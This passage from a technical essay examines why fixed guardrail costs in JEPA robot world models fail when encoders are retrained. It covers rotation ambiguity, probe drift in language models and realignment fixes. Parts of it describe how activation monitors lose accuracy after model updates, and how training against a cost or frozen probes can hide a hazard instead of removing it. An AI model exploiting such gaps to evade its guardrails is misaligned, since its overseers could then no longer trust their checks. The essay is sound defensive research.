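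### The decoder has to be right

JEPA-Shield's conformal margin covers errors in the predicted motion but not in the map of unsafe areas. If the map readout misses a parked car, the shield can approve a path through it, even if the motion prediction is accurate. The guarantee assumes that the decoded limits are at least as strict as the physical ones, and the researchers leave it to others to make sure of this.

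The labels came from the simulators, which supplied positions and unsafe areas for 12,000 to 13,000 drives in each setting. Labelling drives in a real car park would require surveying equipment or human annotators. More labels cannot help where the encoder has lost the information. In the experiment with wax on a hotplate, Kim and colleagues estimated that embeddings from the ordinary camera removed 22 per cent of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, compared with 80 per cent for the thermal camera.

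One response is to take the learned networks out of the final check. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) use a JEPA to rank candidate plans but reject any that break one of eight fixed rules about collisions, joint limits, stopping distance and similar matters. The rules use a specification of the robot and a map of occupied space, and they contain no trained parameters, so retraining the world model cannot alter them. In simulation, the fixed rules cut the share of episodes with a collision from 18 to 4 per cent, and adding the JEPA's ranking reduced it to 3 per cent.

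The rules still depend on their inputs. Zhong and colleagues mention transparent obstacles that a depth sensor misses and people who step into the robot's path after the check. Such gaps may explain some of the remaining collisions.

All these systems also need a quantity that someone can measure. Distance to an obstacle qualifies, because two people who measure it will agree. Distress has no comparable measurement. Engineers could train a readout on human ratings of distress, but this would recreate Byrnes's score model with a different output. A conformal margin would then cover the gap between the readout and the ratings, but not cases where the raters misjudge the person. Deception is harder still, because labeling an answer would require knowing what the system represented as true when it gave that answer. Decoding therefore works well for the knife rule's distances and speeds but leaves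 most of LeCun's social drives ungrounded.

### Omitted hazards and underestimated ones

A guardrail can fail because it leaves out a hazard, or because the system underestimates a hazard that the guardrail covers. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, separates these cases so that engineers do not blame the world model for a missing objective or assume that a complete objective makes up for bad predictions.

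The cube task is an example of an omitted hazard. When Nath and colleagues ran their planner without the height limit, the arm lifted the gripper above 9 cm in every trial. Better predictions would not have prevented this, because nothing in the planner's objective concerned height, and a conformal margin would have had no limit to tighten. Written rules at least make omissions easier to find. For example, JEPA-Shield's list covers collisions, boundaries and jackknifing, so a reader can see that it would allow a car to park across a fire exit.

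Kim and colleagues showed how a world model can underestimate a hazard by having a robot tilt an opaque bottle that could be empty or full of rice. The specification included spilling, and a classifier using the ordinary camera recognised spills almost perfectly once they had happened. But the camera could not show whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the world model assigned a spill a probability below 20 per cent for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper's finger, it made this mistake only once. Calibrating the alarm threshold made the camera-only robot safer but more cautious.

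## Which features of the latent space training pins down

In the tablecloth example, a frozen cost failed because the encoder had changed. The same failure can happen if engineers retrain an encoder on the same kind of data, starting from different random weights. A frozen cost can rely only on features of the latent space that are the same after both training runs.

Statisticians call a feature *identifiable* if all models that do equally well on the training objective agree on it. *Linear identifiability* means training is guaranteed to recover the world's true variables up to a linear map. Each true variable is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, so a linear readout can extract it. The weights may differ between training runs.

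### Recovery up to a rotation

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove the first guarantee of this kind for a JEPA. LeJEPA is the training recipe that LeWorldModel extends to robot control. The proof concerns an idealised world with N independent variables, v = (v₁, …, v_N), such as the temperature of a pan or the position of a gripper. Each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and all of them change by the same rule:

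v′ = ρv + √(1 − ρ²) η

Here η is fresh Gaussian noise, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the present state carries over to the next. A camera turns v into an image through some unknown and possibly very tangled function. The encoder turns the image into a latent state z, which also has N numbers. (Klindt and colleagues write z for the true variables.)

LeJEPA trains the encoder with two loss terms. The alignment term, the average of ‖z′ − z‖², pulls the embeddings of successive images together. SIGReg, also used in LeWorldModel, pushes the embeddings towards a standard Gaussian distribution.

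Theorem 1 states that an encoder whose embeddings have this Gaussian distribution minimises the alignment term if and only if

z = Qv

for some *orthogonal* matrix Q, which means a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. All distances and angles between states are then correct, and only the orientation of the axes is arbitrary.

The proof splits each number in the embedding into a part that is linear in the true variables, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. The linear part has a correlation of ρ with its value at the next moment, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, a purely linear coordinate has a correlation of 0.9 with its successor. If a quadratic part makes up a fifth of the variance, the correlation drops to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882, and the alignment term gets worse. The best encoder is therefore linear, and the Gaussian constraint leaves only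 orthogonal maps. Training doesn't favour any one of these maps, because rotating every embedding changes neither the alignment term nor the Gaussian term. Klindt and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a computer proof assistant, assuming some standard background results.

Their second theorem shows that the Gaussian assumption is essential. Among worlds with independent variables, unchanging statistics and additive noise, the Gaussian is the only distribution for which every optimal encoder is linear. A third theorem covers imperfect training. If the alignment term exceeds its optimum by δ and the covariance of the embeddings differs from the ideal by ε, some orthogonal Q satisfies

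average ‖z − Qv‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0.95, δ = 0.0095 and ε = 0.1, D is 0.1 and the bound is 0.14, summed over all the variables. If ρ were 0.999, the same δ would make D almost 5. So when successive images are nearly identical, an encoder can be very close to the optimum and still distort the variables badly.

### Results inside and outside the assumptions

The theory held at large scale in simulations that met its assumptions. Klindt and colleagues scrambled up to 2,048 variables with a nonlinear function, and a linear readout of the learned embedding recovered them with an R² above 0.999. With 4,096 variables, R² fell to 0.66, but it returned to 0.999 when they increased the number of examples per training step from 256 to 1,024.

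Klindt and colleagues also trained encoders on images of the two-jointed Reacher arm. When they drew the joint angles from the assumed Gaussian process, R² reached 0.95. It was lower when they used recordings of a trained controller reaching for targets. With pairs of consecutive frames, R² was 0.71 for the shoulder and about zero for the wrist. With frames eight steps apart, it was 0.80 and 0.78. A robot that learns from its own work collects similar goal-directed data. They recommend exploration that resembles a random walk, but this would be unsafe for a robot holding a knife.

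Theorem 1 also assumes that all variables change at the same rate. Suppose an encoder has room for two numbers, and the world contains a pan's temperature with ρ = 0.99 and a hand's position with ρ = 0.9. A quadratic function of the temperature has a correlation of 0.99² ≈ 0.98 between successive moments, higher than the hand's 0.9. Alignment therefore improves if the encoder uses its second number for this function instead of the hand's position. The researchers observed this kind of substitution when they gave the variables different rates. This is a serious problem for a guardrail because many hazards arise quickly.

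An encoder also drops variables when its embedding has too few numbers. In a test with eight true variables and a smaller embedding, the encoder kept as many variables as would fit and recovered the rest poorly. It is unknown what determines which ones it keeps. When the embedding had too many numbers, the results depended on how the variables had been scrambled. In one test the surplus numbers collapsed, and in another they encoded nonlinear functions of the true variables. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) points out that in a much wider embedding, a Gaussian distribution alone doesn't determine which directions carry the true variables. LeWorldModel uses 192 numbers for a dot with two coordinates, which is far outside the proven case.

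Two further tests are more encouraging. World models for planning also need a learned predictor, which the theorem doesn't cover, but R² stayed at about 0.99 in simulations that included one. Klindt and colleagues also tested linear readouts on photographs, whose true variables are unknown, using nine annotated factors such as pose and background. Guessing would score 50 per cent, while average accuracy was 68 per cent for LeJEPA and 59 and 63 per cent for two other methods trained on the same images.

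### Costs that no rotation can change

For a designer of fixed costs, Theorem 4 is the most important result. It assumes that z = Qv and that the cost ℓ of a state and an action satisfies

ℓ(Rz, a) = ℓ(z, a) for every orthogonal R.

Planning in the latent space with this cost then selects the same actions, at the same total cost, as planning in the true variables. For any sequence of actions, the latent trajectory is a rotated copy of the true one, and rotation leaves the cost of each step unchanged. Every plan therefore has the same total cost in both spaces, so the plan with the lowest total cost is also the same. The theorem assumes that each action's effects are predicted correctly.

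This looks like the guarantee LeCun's design needs, because an engineer could write the cost once and use it with any encoder that meets the conditions. But very few costs qualify. Klindt and colleagues do not draw the following consequence, though it takes only a few lines to derive. Take two latent states of the same length, where length means ‖z‖ = √(z₁² + … + z_N²). Some rotation turns the first into the second, so the condition forces them to have the same cost. This is true of every such pair, and therefore

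ℓ(z, a) = f(‖z‖, a)

for some function f. A cost on a single state can depend only on the length of z and on the action.

Such a cost can't single out heat or harm. If everything else is average, a pan three standard deviations hotter than average, a pan three standard deviations colder and a gripper three standard deviations to the left all have latent vectors of the same length, so the cost must be the same for all three.

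In a Gaussian world, longer states are less probable, so such a cost can at most penalise unusual situations, and only crudely. With 192 variables, the squared length averages 192 and typically varies by about 20 in either direction, while a dangerously hot pan at three standard deviations adds only about 8. Limits on the action itself still work, because actions don't pass through the encoder. For example, a cap on the torque the robot commands has the same effect whatever Q is.

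Distance to a goal escapes the restriction because it compares two states. If the encoder processes both the current image and the goal photograph, then

‖Qv − Qv*‖ = ‖v − v*‖

and Q cancels out, as long as engineers re-encode the photograph after retraining. A goal stored as a list of numbers from the old encoder would end up pointing to some other situation.

Klindt and colleagues also list linear costs, w · z, among those the theorem covers, provided engineers specify the weights w in the learned coordinates. But the condition as written excludes them, because rotating z changes w · z. The planner does still correctly minimise *some* weighted sum of the true variables, since w · z = (Qᵀw) · v, and if engineers fitted w to thermometer readings, that sum is the temperature. After retraining, the same w gives a different sum. The paper requires the encoder, the transition model and the cost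 to be consistent with one another in the learned coordinates, and a cost that stays frozen when the encoder changes cannot meet that requirement.

The paper's planning experiment tests only goal-reaching. For 30 pairs of start and goal images of the Reacher arm, the researchers drew a straight line between the two embeddings and matched points along it to the nearest of 10,000 encoded images. With the encoder trained on Gaussian poses, the resulting paths were statistically indistinguishable in length from ideal ones. The encoder trained on the controller's recordings produced longer, curved paths. These results are good evidence that the geometry of the latent space is right when the assumptions hold, but the experiment involved no search over actions and no guardrail.

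### A heat limit before and after retraining

A world with two variables, v = (heat, position), makes the problem concrete. Suppose the first encoder happens to recover them exactly, so that z = v. An engineer writes the guardrail cost

G(z) = max(0, z₁ − 1)

which penalises heat more than one standard deviation above average. The engineers then retrain the encoder, and the new one turns everything by 90 degrees.

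| Situation | Old latent state | Old cost | New latent state | New cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous heat, central position | (3, 0) | 2 | (0, 3) | 0 |
| Normal heat, far left | (0, −3) | 0 | (3, 0) | 2 |
| Normal heat, central position | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The guardrail now ignores heat and keeps the robot away from the left side of the table. The training statistics would not reveal this change, because both training terms have the same values as before, a retrained predictor can be just as accurate, and the distance between any two situations listed in the table is the same under both encoders.

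In higher dimensions, an old readout becomes almost uncorrelated with its variable after retraining. Suppose a readout along a direction w gives the heat exactly, and retraining applies a random rotation in 192 dimensions. The correlation between the new reading and the true heat is then the cosine of the angle between w and a random direction, which is equivalent to one coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of the vector's 192 coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/192, and a coordinate's typical size is about 1/√192 ≈ 0.07. The correlation is therefore about ±0.07, and the reading accounts for about half a per cent of the variance in heat.

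Counting alarms would not reveal the failure either. Before retraining, heat exceeds the limit of one standard deviation about 16 per cent of the time, so the guardrail imposes a cost that often. After retraining, the reading still follows a standard bell curve and exceeds the limit just as often. But a pan at three standard deviations, which always incurred a cost before, now has between about an 11 and a 22 per cent chance of incurring one, depending on the sign of the correlation.

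These figures are for separate training runs, whose orientations are unrelated. An encoder that continues training starts from its old orientation and may stay close to it, but neither training term would pull it back if it drifted. How far encoders drift in practice has to be measured.

### Translating the cost

Engineers can recover the rotation by running the same images through both encoders. This gives pairs of latent states related by z_new = R z_old, where R is orthogonal. The best estimate of R minimises the sum of ‖z_new − R z_old‖² over the pairs and has a standard solution:

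1. Add up the matrices z_new z_oldᵀ for all pairs.
2. Factor the total as USVᵀ, its singular value decomposition.
3. Set R = UVᵀ.

Klindt and colleagues use a singular value decomposition in the same way to compare embeddings with the true variables in their simulations. In the heat example, the pair (3, 0) → (0, 3) leaves two possibilities, a 90-degree rotation or a reflection that swaps the axes. A second pair, (0, 1) → (−1, 0), rules out the reflection. In 192 dimensions, 192 linearly independent pairs are enough if the relation is exact, and the images don't need labels. Engineers would use more pairs to average out errors.

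The translated cost is G(Rᵀz). For the dangerous state, Rᵀ turns (0, 3) back into (3, 0), and G returns the correct cost, 2. G is frozen, so it cannot add this translation itself, but engineers could put Rᵀ in front of it. They would then have to update Rᵀ after every retraining, and whoever controls that update also controls what the guardrail penalises. If the agent's own learning performed the update, freezing G would protect very little.

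Re-encoding a goal photograph suggests another approach. Suppose engineers store a picture A in which the pan is three standard deviations too hot and everything else is average. The current encoder turns it into z_A, and the cost becomes

max(0, (z_A · z)/3 − 1)

For the dangerous state, z_A · z is 9 under either encoder, so the cost is 2 under both. The formula and the photograph stay fixed while the photograph's embedding changes with the encoder, which makes this cost a fixed function of images rather than latent states. Real pictures rarely differ from the average in just one respect, so engineers would need a weighted combination of many pictures. The method also assumes that retraining only rotates the latent space, and any nonlinear distortion in the new encoder would carry over to the cost.

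### From a rotation to a list of unnamed variables

More structure in the data can narrow the ambiguity. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) uses structure in the images, because the embeddings form a Gaussian cloud that looks the same after any rotation. It defines a variable's *footprint* as the set of observed quantities, such as pixels, that the variable affects. Suppose heat affects pixels 1 and 2, while position affects pixels 2 and 3, making four dependencies. If the encoder rotates the two variables by 45 degrees, each mixed variable affects all three pixels, and the count rises to six. DSReg searches for the rotation with the fewest dependencies.

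Zheng and colleagues prove that this recovers each true variable up to order and sign, under three conditions. The encoder must already have recovered the variables up to a rotation, no two variables may affect exactly the same set of pixels, and the variables' effects on a pixel must not cancel out when mixed. The sets may overlap, and one may contain another, as when lighting affects every pixel and a cup affects only a few. DSReg estimates how the observations change with the embedding around a sample of points, then minimises the summed size of those effects. It needs no labels and works on an encoder that has already been trained.

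In a test with rendered scenes of simple shapes, the average correlation between recovered variables and their matched true variables rose from 0.64 to 0.92. A rotation loses no information, so readouts that use the whole embedding performed as before. All the experiments use simulated or rendered data.

Variables with identical footprints stay mixed, because a footprint records which pixels a variable affects but not how it affects them. This could matter for LeCun's social drives, since DSReg cannot separate pain from physical effort if both alter the same parts of a face.

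Actions can also remove the rotation ambiguity. In *I Act Therefore I Am*, Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) prove that a JEPA-style objective can recover each variable up to order and an invertible rescaling, without assuming that the variables are Gaussian. The robot's actions must have enough different effects on how the variables evolve. With N variables the proof uses 2N + 1 actions, which is 385 for 192 variables. The condition fails if some variable evolves the same way whatever the robot does, such as the mood of a bystander it cannot influence, because the matrix in the proof then has a row of zeros.

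| Result | What can differ between two encoders | What a fixed limit on heat still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 (Klindt and colleagues) | Any rotation or reflection | The direction that represents heat |
| DSReg (Zheng and colleagues) | Order and sign | The coordinate for heat, and which end is hot |
| Action variety (Liu and colleagues) | Order and a rescaling of each variable | The coordinate, which end is hot, and where the limit falls on its new scale |

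Even under DSReg, a frozen cost that reads heat from the first coordinate would rarely work after retraining. If the order and signs of 192 variables are random, the first coordinate represents heat with the right sign in one of every 384 runs on average. Finding the right coordinate takes few labelled examples, however. In a simulation with eight variables, Zheng and colleagues used eight labelled examples to choose one coordinate for each variable and fit its scale. The resulting readouts were worse than always guessing the average before DSReg, but afterwards they were nearly as accurate as readouts that used every coordinate. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) instead identifies variables during training, by aligning a JEPA's latent states with measured physical states.

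Retraining on new data can also change the units. Because training standardises every variable, a limit of 1 means one standard deviation above the average of the training data. Suppose the pan's temperature averaged 60 degrees with a standard deviation of 20 in the old data, and averages 100 with a standard deviation of 40 in the new. A limit of 1 would then stop the robot at 140 degrees instead of 80, even if the encoder kept heat on the same axis with the same sign.

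Harm also may not be one of the variables. Whether the arm is pressing on a hand depends on the positions of the gripper and the hand and on how much force the arm applies. Even an encoder that recovered all of these perfectly would represent them separately, and an engineer would still have to write the function that combines them into a guardrail.

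## What happens to a fixed cost when the encoder is retrained

In the heat example, retraining rotated the latent space but kept everything the old encoder had represented, so a translation could make the guardrail work again. Retraining on real data can also destroy information the guardrail depends on, or add distinctions that nobody considered when writing it.

The cost of a situation x, such as a gripper resting on a hand, is

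C(x) = G(Enc(x))

LeCun requires only G, the function on latent states, to be immutable. The planner's behaviour depends on C, which assigns a cost to each real situation, and C can change whenever Enc does, even if G's code stays fixed. To keep C the same while the encoder learns, engineers have to either change something else to compensate or restrict what the encoder may learn.

### Information that moves, disappears or appears

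*Representation drift* is a change, during further training, in how an encoder represents the same situation. If drift is the only change, the latent state still encodes the approaching hand, but along a different direction, as in the tablecloth example.

Information loss is more serious because no readout can repair it, as with the block in the maze experiment. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) suggests how this could happen in LeWorldModel. In one benchmark, the robot's pusher and the objects account for very little of the change between frames, so leaving them out barely affects the prediction loss. The paper's hypothesis is that the encoder drops their state, the predictor then copies the current latent state forward, and every plan gets nearly the same cost. The encoder might drop a hand at the edge of a wide camera view for the same reason.

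Retraining can also create distinctions that the cost was not fitted to score. Suppose the old encoder gave toy knives and kitchen knives the same latent state, and the new one separates them along a coordinate z₃ that used to be zero. When a linear cost w · z was fitted to the old latent states, any value of the weight w₃ fitted the data equally well. If the fitting procedure left w₃ at 0, the cost still treats both knives alike. If it left w₃ at an arbitrary value such as −0.4, then z₃ = 2 lowers a kitchen knife's danger score by 0.8.

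Engineers can partly tell these changes apart by testing three readouts on the same labelled images:

- The *frozen readout* is the original function, applied directly to the new latent states.
- The *realigned readout* is the original function with a map in front of it, like Rᵀ in the heat example, that converts new latent states into old ones.
- The *refitted readout* is a new function, trained on the new latent states of labelled images.

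| What retraining did | Frozen readout | Realigned readout | Refitted readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved the information | Fails | Works | Works |
| Lost the information | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Added a distinction | May work on old cases | May work on old cases | Works on old cases |

The diagnosis depends on how flexible the map and the readouts are. A refitted linear readout can fail because no weighted sum can extract the information in its new form, so engineers should try a small network before concluding that the information is lost. New distinctions are the hardest to detect because all three readouts can pass a test made of old images with old labels, so engineers have to think of testing the new distinction itself, such as the one between the two knives.

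### Measurements from language models

The systematic measurements come from language models, where researchers fit probes that extract some property of the text from a network's internal activations. These activations correspond to latent states, but the networks learn to predict words rather than the embeddings of future images, so the measurements are only a rough guide to JEPAs.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports the fastest drift. Probes fitted to small language models fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, for all three random seeds. Probes transferred between models with different seeds also failed, in all six pairings. An affine map (a matrix plus a constant shift) fitted on about 7,000 unlabelled pairs of activations restored the probes' original performance in all nine cases, so the information was still present but encoded differently.

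A purely rotational map recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. Maps that changed only one or four directions recovered almost none of it, while maps that made non-orthogonal changes in 16 to 64 directions recovered nearly all of it. The theorem that an ideal JEPA's training runs differ only by a rotation therefore doesn't describe these networks, and relying on it to repair a readout would have left much of the error in place.

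Dingeto also produced a clear case of information loss by training models to move their activations closer to an approximate reconstruction of those activations. Even newly fitted probes lost accuracy at every tested strength of the training term, yet the models predicted text as well as before. So good performance at the main task is no evidence that the information a guardrail relies on has survived.

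Ordinary fine-tuning causes milder but still frequent failures. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted probes to two language models to detect four properties, such as harmful requests and personal information, then froze the probes. After twelve kinds of model update, Duan measured the AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The comparison covered 2,520 combinations of model, property, update, layer and seed.

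| Update | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (storing weights less precisely) | 1–3% of cases | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with small added weight matrices (LoRA) | 43% | 14% |
| The same fine-tuning on a quantised model | 54% | 14% |

Scores fell by at least 0.05 in 57 per cent of cases for probes for personal information, compared with 8 per cent for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Some of the fine-tuning directly changed how the models handled personal information, which may explain part of the difference. A robot's guardrail could degrade in a similar way if engineers retrained the encoder on the hazard the guardrail covers, for example to recognise hands better.

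A small fall in AUC can also hide a larger practical loss. For probes that detect high-stakes situations, the median AUC fell by only 0.014, but with thresholds set to allow 1 per cent false alarms, the median share of high-stakes prompts they caught fell by about 12 percentage points. Guardrails that should only rarely interrupt normal work use thresholds like this.

Most of the lost accuracy in Duan's experiments was recoverable. In a sample of 42 cases, refitting the probes recovered a median of 98 per cent of the loss. In a separate set of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and an unlabelled map repaired all of them. Duan counted recovering half of the lost AUC as a repair, which is lenient, but typical results were much better. Probes for personal information, for example, returned to their pre-update AUC of about 0.86. Maps fitted on mismatched pairs made the probes much worse, which confirms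 that the repairs depended on correct pairing.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) reports a less reassuring pattern in a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write code. The probe identified which of several items in a prompt belonged to a given name. A frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against attributing that half to drift and the other half to lost information. The refitted probe may have missed information that a different probe could extract, and they did not test a realigned probe.

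Their work also shows how much a network can learn to represent after an early probe would have been frozen. During the original training of Pythia-1.4B, another language model, probes for the same kind of pairing rose in accuracy from 0.26 to 0.97 (guessing among the six items in the prompt would give 0.17). A cost fixed early in training could hardly have used a distinction the network did not yet represent clearly.

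### The closest tests in a planner

No published experiment appears to have kept a cost fixed during long retraining of the encoder in a JEPA or robot world model. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) report the closest comparison in an appendix to *JEPA-TTT*. They trained a small network, the *reward head*, to estimate task progress from LeWorldModel's embeddings, then froze it and used it to score imagined plans. The frozen head works like a fixed cost with the sign reversed.

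The researchers changed the physics of four simulated tasks in two ways each, for example by rotating the robot's commands. They then let the model learn as it acted, updating either the predictor alone or the predictor and the last stage of the encoder. The average score was 0.299 with the encoder frozen and 0.297 with it learning, so the fixed reward head seems to have kept working despite the change. But the encoder hardly changed, because it received only one very small update each time the robot replanned (at most 10 times in most episodes and 60 in the longest) and then returned to its original weights. Dingeto's probes failed after training many times longer than this.

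That updating method comes from *AdaJEPA*, by Wang, Bounou, LeCun and colleagues (2026). They trained a decoder to turn the original latent states into pictures, and it still produced usable pictures after similarly light updates. But when the robot pushed a red block, the decoder sometimes drew the grey block from its training data, and it drew an unfamiliar shape as a similar familiar one. A guardrail cost fitted to the same latent space might likewise score an unfamiliar blade as if it were a spoon.

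Retraining the predictor can also change what a fixed cost penalises, even if the encoder stays frozen. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?*, separate the prediction error into an offset b shared by all actions and a part d(a) that depends on the action. If z⁺(a) is the true next latent state and g the encoded goal, the planner's cost is

‖z⁺(a) + b + d(a) − g‖ = ‖z⁺(a) + d(a) − (g − b)‖

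If the predictions for all actions share an error b, the effect is the same as moving the goal from g to g − b. On an object-pushing task, this shared error made up 43 to 79 per cent of the error, depending on the object's shape. Letting the predictor learn during the task raised the success rate by 28.3 percentage points, and correcting only the part of the prediction common to all actions raised it by 25.7 points.

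The same algebra applies to a guardrail with cost max(0, w · z − c), where an offset b in the predictions changes the effective limit from c to c − w · b. With a heat limit of 1 and w · b = −0.5, a planner would accept outcomes whose true heat is up to 1.5 standard deviations above average. Updating the predictor can correct such an error or introduce a new one, even if G and the encoder stay the same.

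### The price of each remedy

| Remedy | What stays fixed | Main price |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the encoder | Encoder and cost | Perception stops improving |
| Refit the cost | Labelled images | The cost is no longer immutable |
| Realign with a map | Old encoder and cost | Paired states and regular checks |
| Update in versions | Everything between releases | Slow learning, repeated testing |
| Train the encoder to suit its readouts | The list of things it must represent | Labels and continued extra training |

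Freezing the encoder does little harm when only the physics changes. Zhang and colleagues' main method keeps the encoder and the reward head fixed and lets the predictor retain what it learns from one episode to the next. After 500 episodes, the average prediction error had fallen by 83 per cent. The best planning scores averaged 0.68, compared with 0.27 for a model that did not learn.

The method assumes that the task stays the same, and Zhang and colleagues say it is not designed for visual changes. In the AdaJEPA experiments, updating only the predictor was less effective when the images or the layout of a maze changed. Wang and colleagues conclude that latent world models "should continue to be trained at deployment, rather than kept frozen". LeCun's own research group is therefore recommending the kind of learning that puts his fixed costs at risk. Engineers could keep a frozen copy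 of the encoder for the guardrails while the original keeps learning. But they would need a separate predictor for the frozen copy's latent space, and the guardrails would never benefit from improvements in the original.

Refitting the cost lets perception improve. As with Leventov's slow updates, only the labelled examples and the people responsible for them stay fixed, so someone has to keep the agent from influencing the labels or the fitting procedure.

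Every refit also produces a new function with its own errors. Two versions might each be right about 99.9 per cent of plans but wrong about different ones, so tests of the old version give little assurance about the plans a strong search will find under the new one. A latent safety filter would need a new value function and fallback policy as well as a new classifier. Engineers would have to check the refitted function on both predicted states and encoded images, as Singh found with the learned planning cost.

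Fitting the realignment map needs no new labels, but engineers must keep the old encoder to produce pairs of old and new latent states. The map minimises average error over those pairs. Suppose 10 of 10,000 images show a hand under the gripper. A squared error of 1 on each of those 10 would raise the average by only 0.001. Realignment therefore reduces the need for trusted labels but doesn't remove it, because engineers would still need to test the map separately on labelled images of rare hazards.

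An outdated correction can be worse than none. When Niu and colleagues estimated the prediction offset during one episode and reused it in the next, success was 45 per cent with a familiar object and 16 per cent with an unfamiliar one, compared with 49 and 25 per cent without any correction. Re-estimating the offset after each group of actions gave 72 and 41 per cent. This correction applies to the predictor, but a map between encoders could become outdated in the same way if the encoders keep changing.

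Even a perfect map can only translate new latent states into states the old encoder could represent. If the old encoder represented toy and kitchen knives identically, the map should give both the same old state, and the realigned cost will be the same for both. The agent's world model could then predict exactly what a sharp blade will do, while its guardrail would still not distinguish the blade from a toy.

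If engineers update in versions, as Leventov proposed, they can focus testing on the guardrails most likely to fail. Duan trained a predictor to rank probes by risk before anyone tested them on the updated model. When engineers could recheck only 30 per cent of the cases, they found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops with its ranking than with simpler methods. Duan recommends such rankings for deciding what to test first, not as a substitute for testing.

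Each test should compare the new version with the original labels instead of the previous release. If engineers accept any release whose danger direction has a cosine of at least 0.99 with the previous one, each release can rotate that direction by about 8 degrees. Eleven such rotations, all the same way in one plane, add up to about 89 degrees, so every release could pass even though the final direction is nearly perpendicular to the first. Chained maps could accumulate errors in a similar way, which is a reason to fit each new map directly to the original encoder.

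### Training the encoder to keep readouts valid

The remaining remedy restricts how the encoder may change. Le, Cao and colleagues did this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) with language models that learn to score answers. Their method, Anchor, keeps a frozen copy of the original network and penalizes the squared distance between its activations and those of the network being trained. Anchor often but not always helped the models transfer to new data. In one comparison it raised a strong model's advantage over the weaker model that supervised it from 0.60 to 4.41 percentage points, while in another the strong model ended 2.61 points behind. The researchers did not test whether old readouts still worked.

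A fixed cost can misread a retrained encoder's output even when the latent vectors have changed little on average. In a latent space of 192 numbers, a mean squared change of 0.01 per number gives a total distance of √1.92 ≈ 1.39. If the change has a random direction, a linear readout of length 1 shifts by only about 0.1, but if the change points along the readout, the shift is 1.39. A pan 2.3 standard deviations too hot could then have a reading of 0.91 and stay below a limit of 1. A stronger penalty on latent changes would reduce this risk but also leave the encoder less room to learn.

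Engineers could instead train the encoder to keep particular information readable. Dingeto's RECAP method trains small linear readouts together with the main network, using external labels. In a language model with 160 million parameters, keeping 64 chosen words readable had no clearly measurable effect on text prediction. With 512 words, the model's average probability for the correct next token fell by roughly 13 to 18 per cent, judging by the increase in its loss.

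This protection has to continue for as long as the network learns. With RECAP, a fresh probe correctly identified which of the 64 words had appeared eight positions earlier 99 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 32 per cent after 250 training steps without the extra readouts, and to 17 per cent after 2,000 steps, close to an ordinary model's 14 per cent. Applying the extra training at every tenth step kept accuracy at 89 per cent. For a robot, engineers would have to supply labelled images of hazards throughout its learning.

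RECAP keeps information available to a new readout but doesn't keep an old one correct, because its own readouts change along with the network. To preserve an existing cost, engineers would have to freeze it and train the encoder so that the cost gives the right values on labelled images. If they instead trained the encoder to make the cost low, the encoder could lower the cost of pressing on a hand by no longer representing the hand. LeCun's plan to let gradients of the cost reach the perception module creates this risk unless another part of the training prevents it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that fine-tuning language models to satisfy frozen probes left the unwanted behaviour largely in place, and that the probed properties can remain linearly readable after probe-guided training.

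Labels make the training safer only for what people have labelled. When Dingeto tested RECAP on words outside the chosen list, probes detected false statements about those words no better than probes on an ordinary model did. An engineer can put hands and hot pans on the list today. If the encoder later learns to tell two kinds of blade apart, someone still has to decide how the cost should differ between them.

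## Hardwired signals outside the latent space, with predictors that keep learning

Training the encoder to keep hazards readable requires labelled images for as long as the encoder keeps learning. For a few quantities, the robot can produce the labels itself. A thermometer, a torque sensor and a battery gauge report in the same units even when the encoder changes. Engineers could therefore compute the fixed part of the cost only from raw sensor readings, and train a predictor to recognise the latent states that come before bad readings. When the encoder changes, the predictor makes mistakes, but new sensor readings reveal them and further training corrects them.

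LeCun's critic could serve as this predictor, but restricting the intrinsic cost to sensor readings changes his design. His intrinsic cost can score a predicted state directly. Imagined futures have no sensor readings, so under this restriction the critic has to score every imagined plan. The definition of the signal stays fixed, but the function that guides the planner changes with experience, so the guarantee is weaker than that of a guardrail that learning cannot alter.

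The memory would also have to change, because the latent states it stored before retraining belong to the old latent space, and a critic trained on them would relearn the old directions. Engineers could instead store the camera images and re-encode them after each retraining, as they would a goal photograph. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a preview of LeCun's paper, lists exactly how to train the critic among the questions still to be settled.

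### One cycle of correction

In the earlier heat example, retraining turned a two-number latent space by 90 degrees, so that the second number came to represent heat instead of the first. Suppose a linear critic, V(z) = w · z, predicts the thermometer reading r in standard deviations above average. Its weights before retraining were w = (1, 0), which was exactly right. After each new reading, training applies the update

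w ← w + 0.1 × (r − w · z) × z

The bracketed term is the prediction error. If the critic predicted too little heat, the update adjusts its weights so that it predicts more heat for similar latent states.

| What the robot does | Latent state | Predicted | Reading | Error | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
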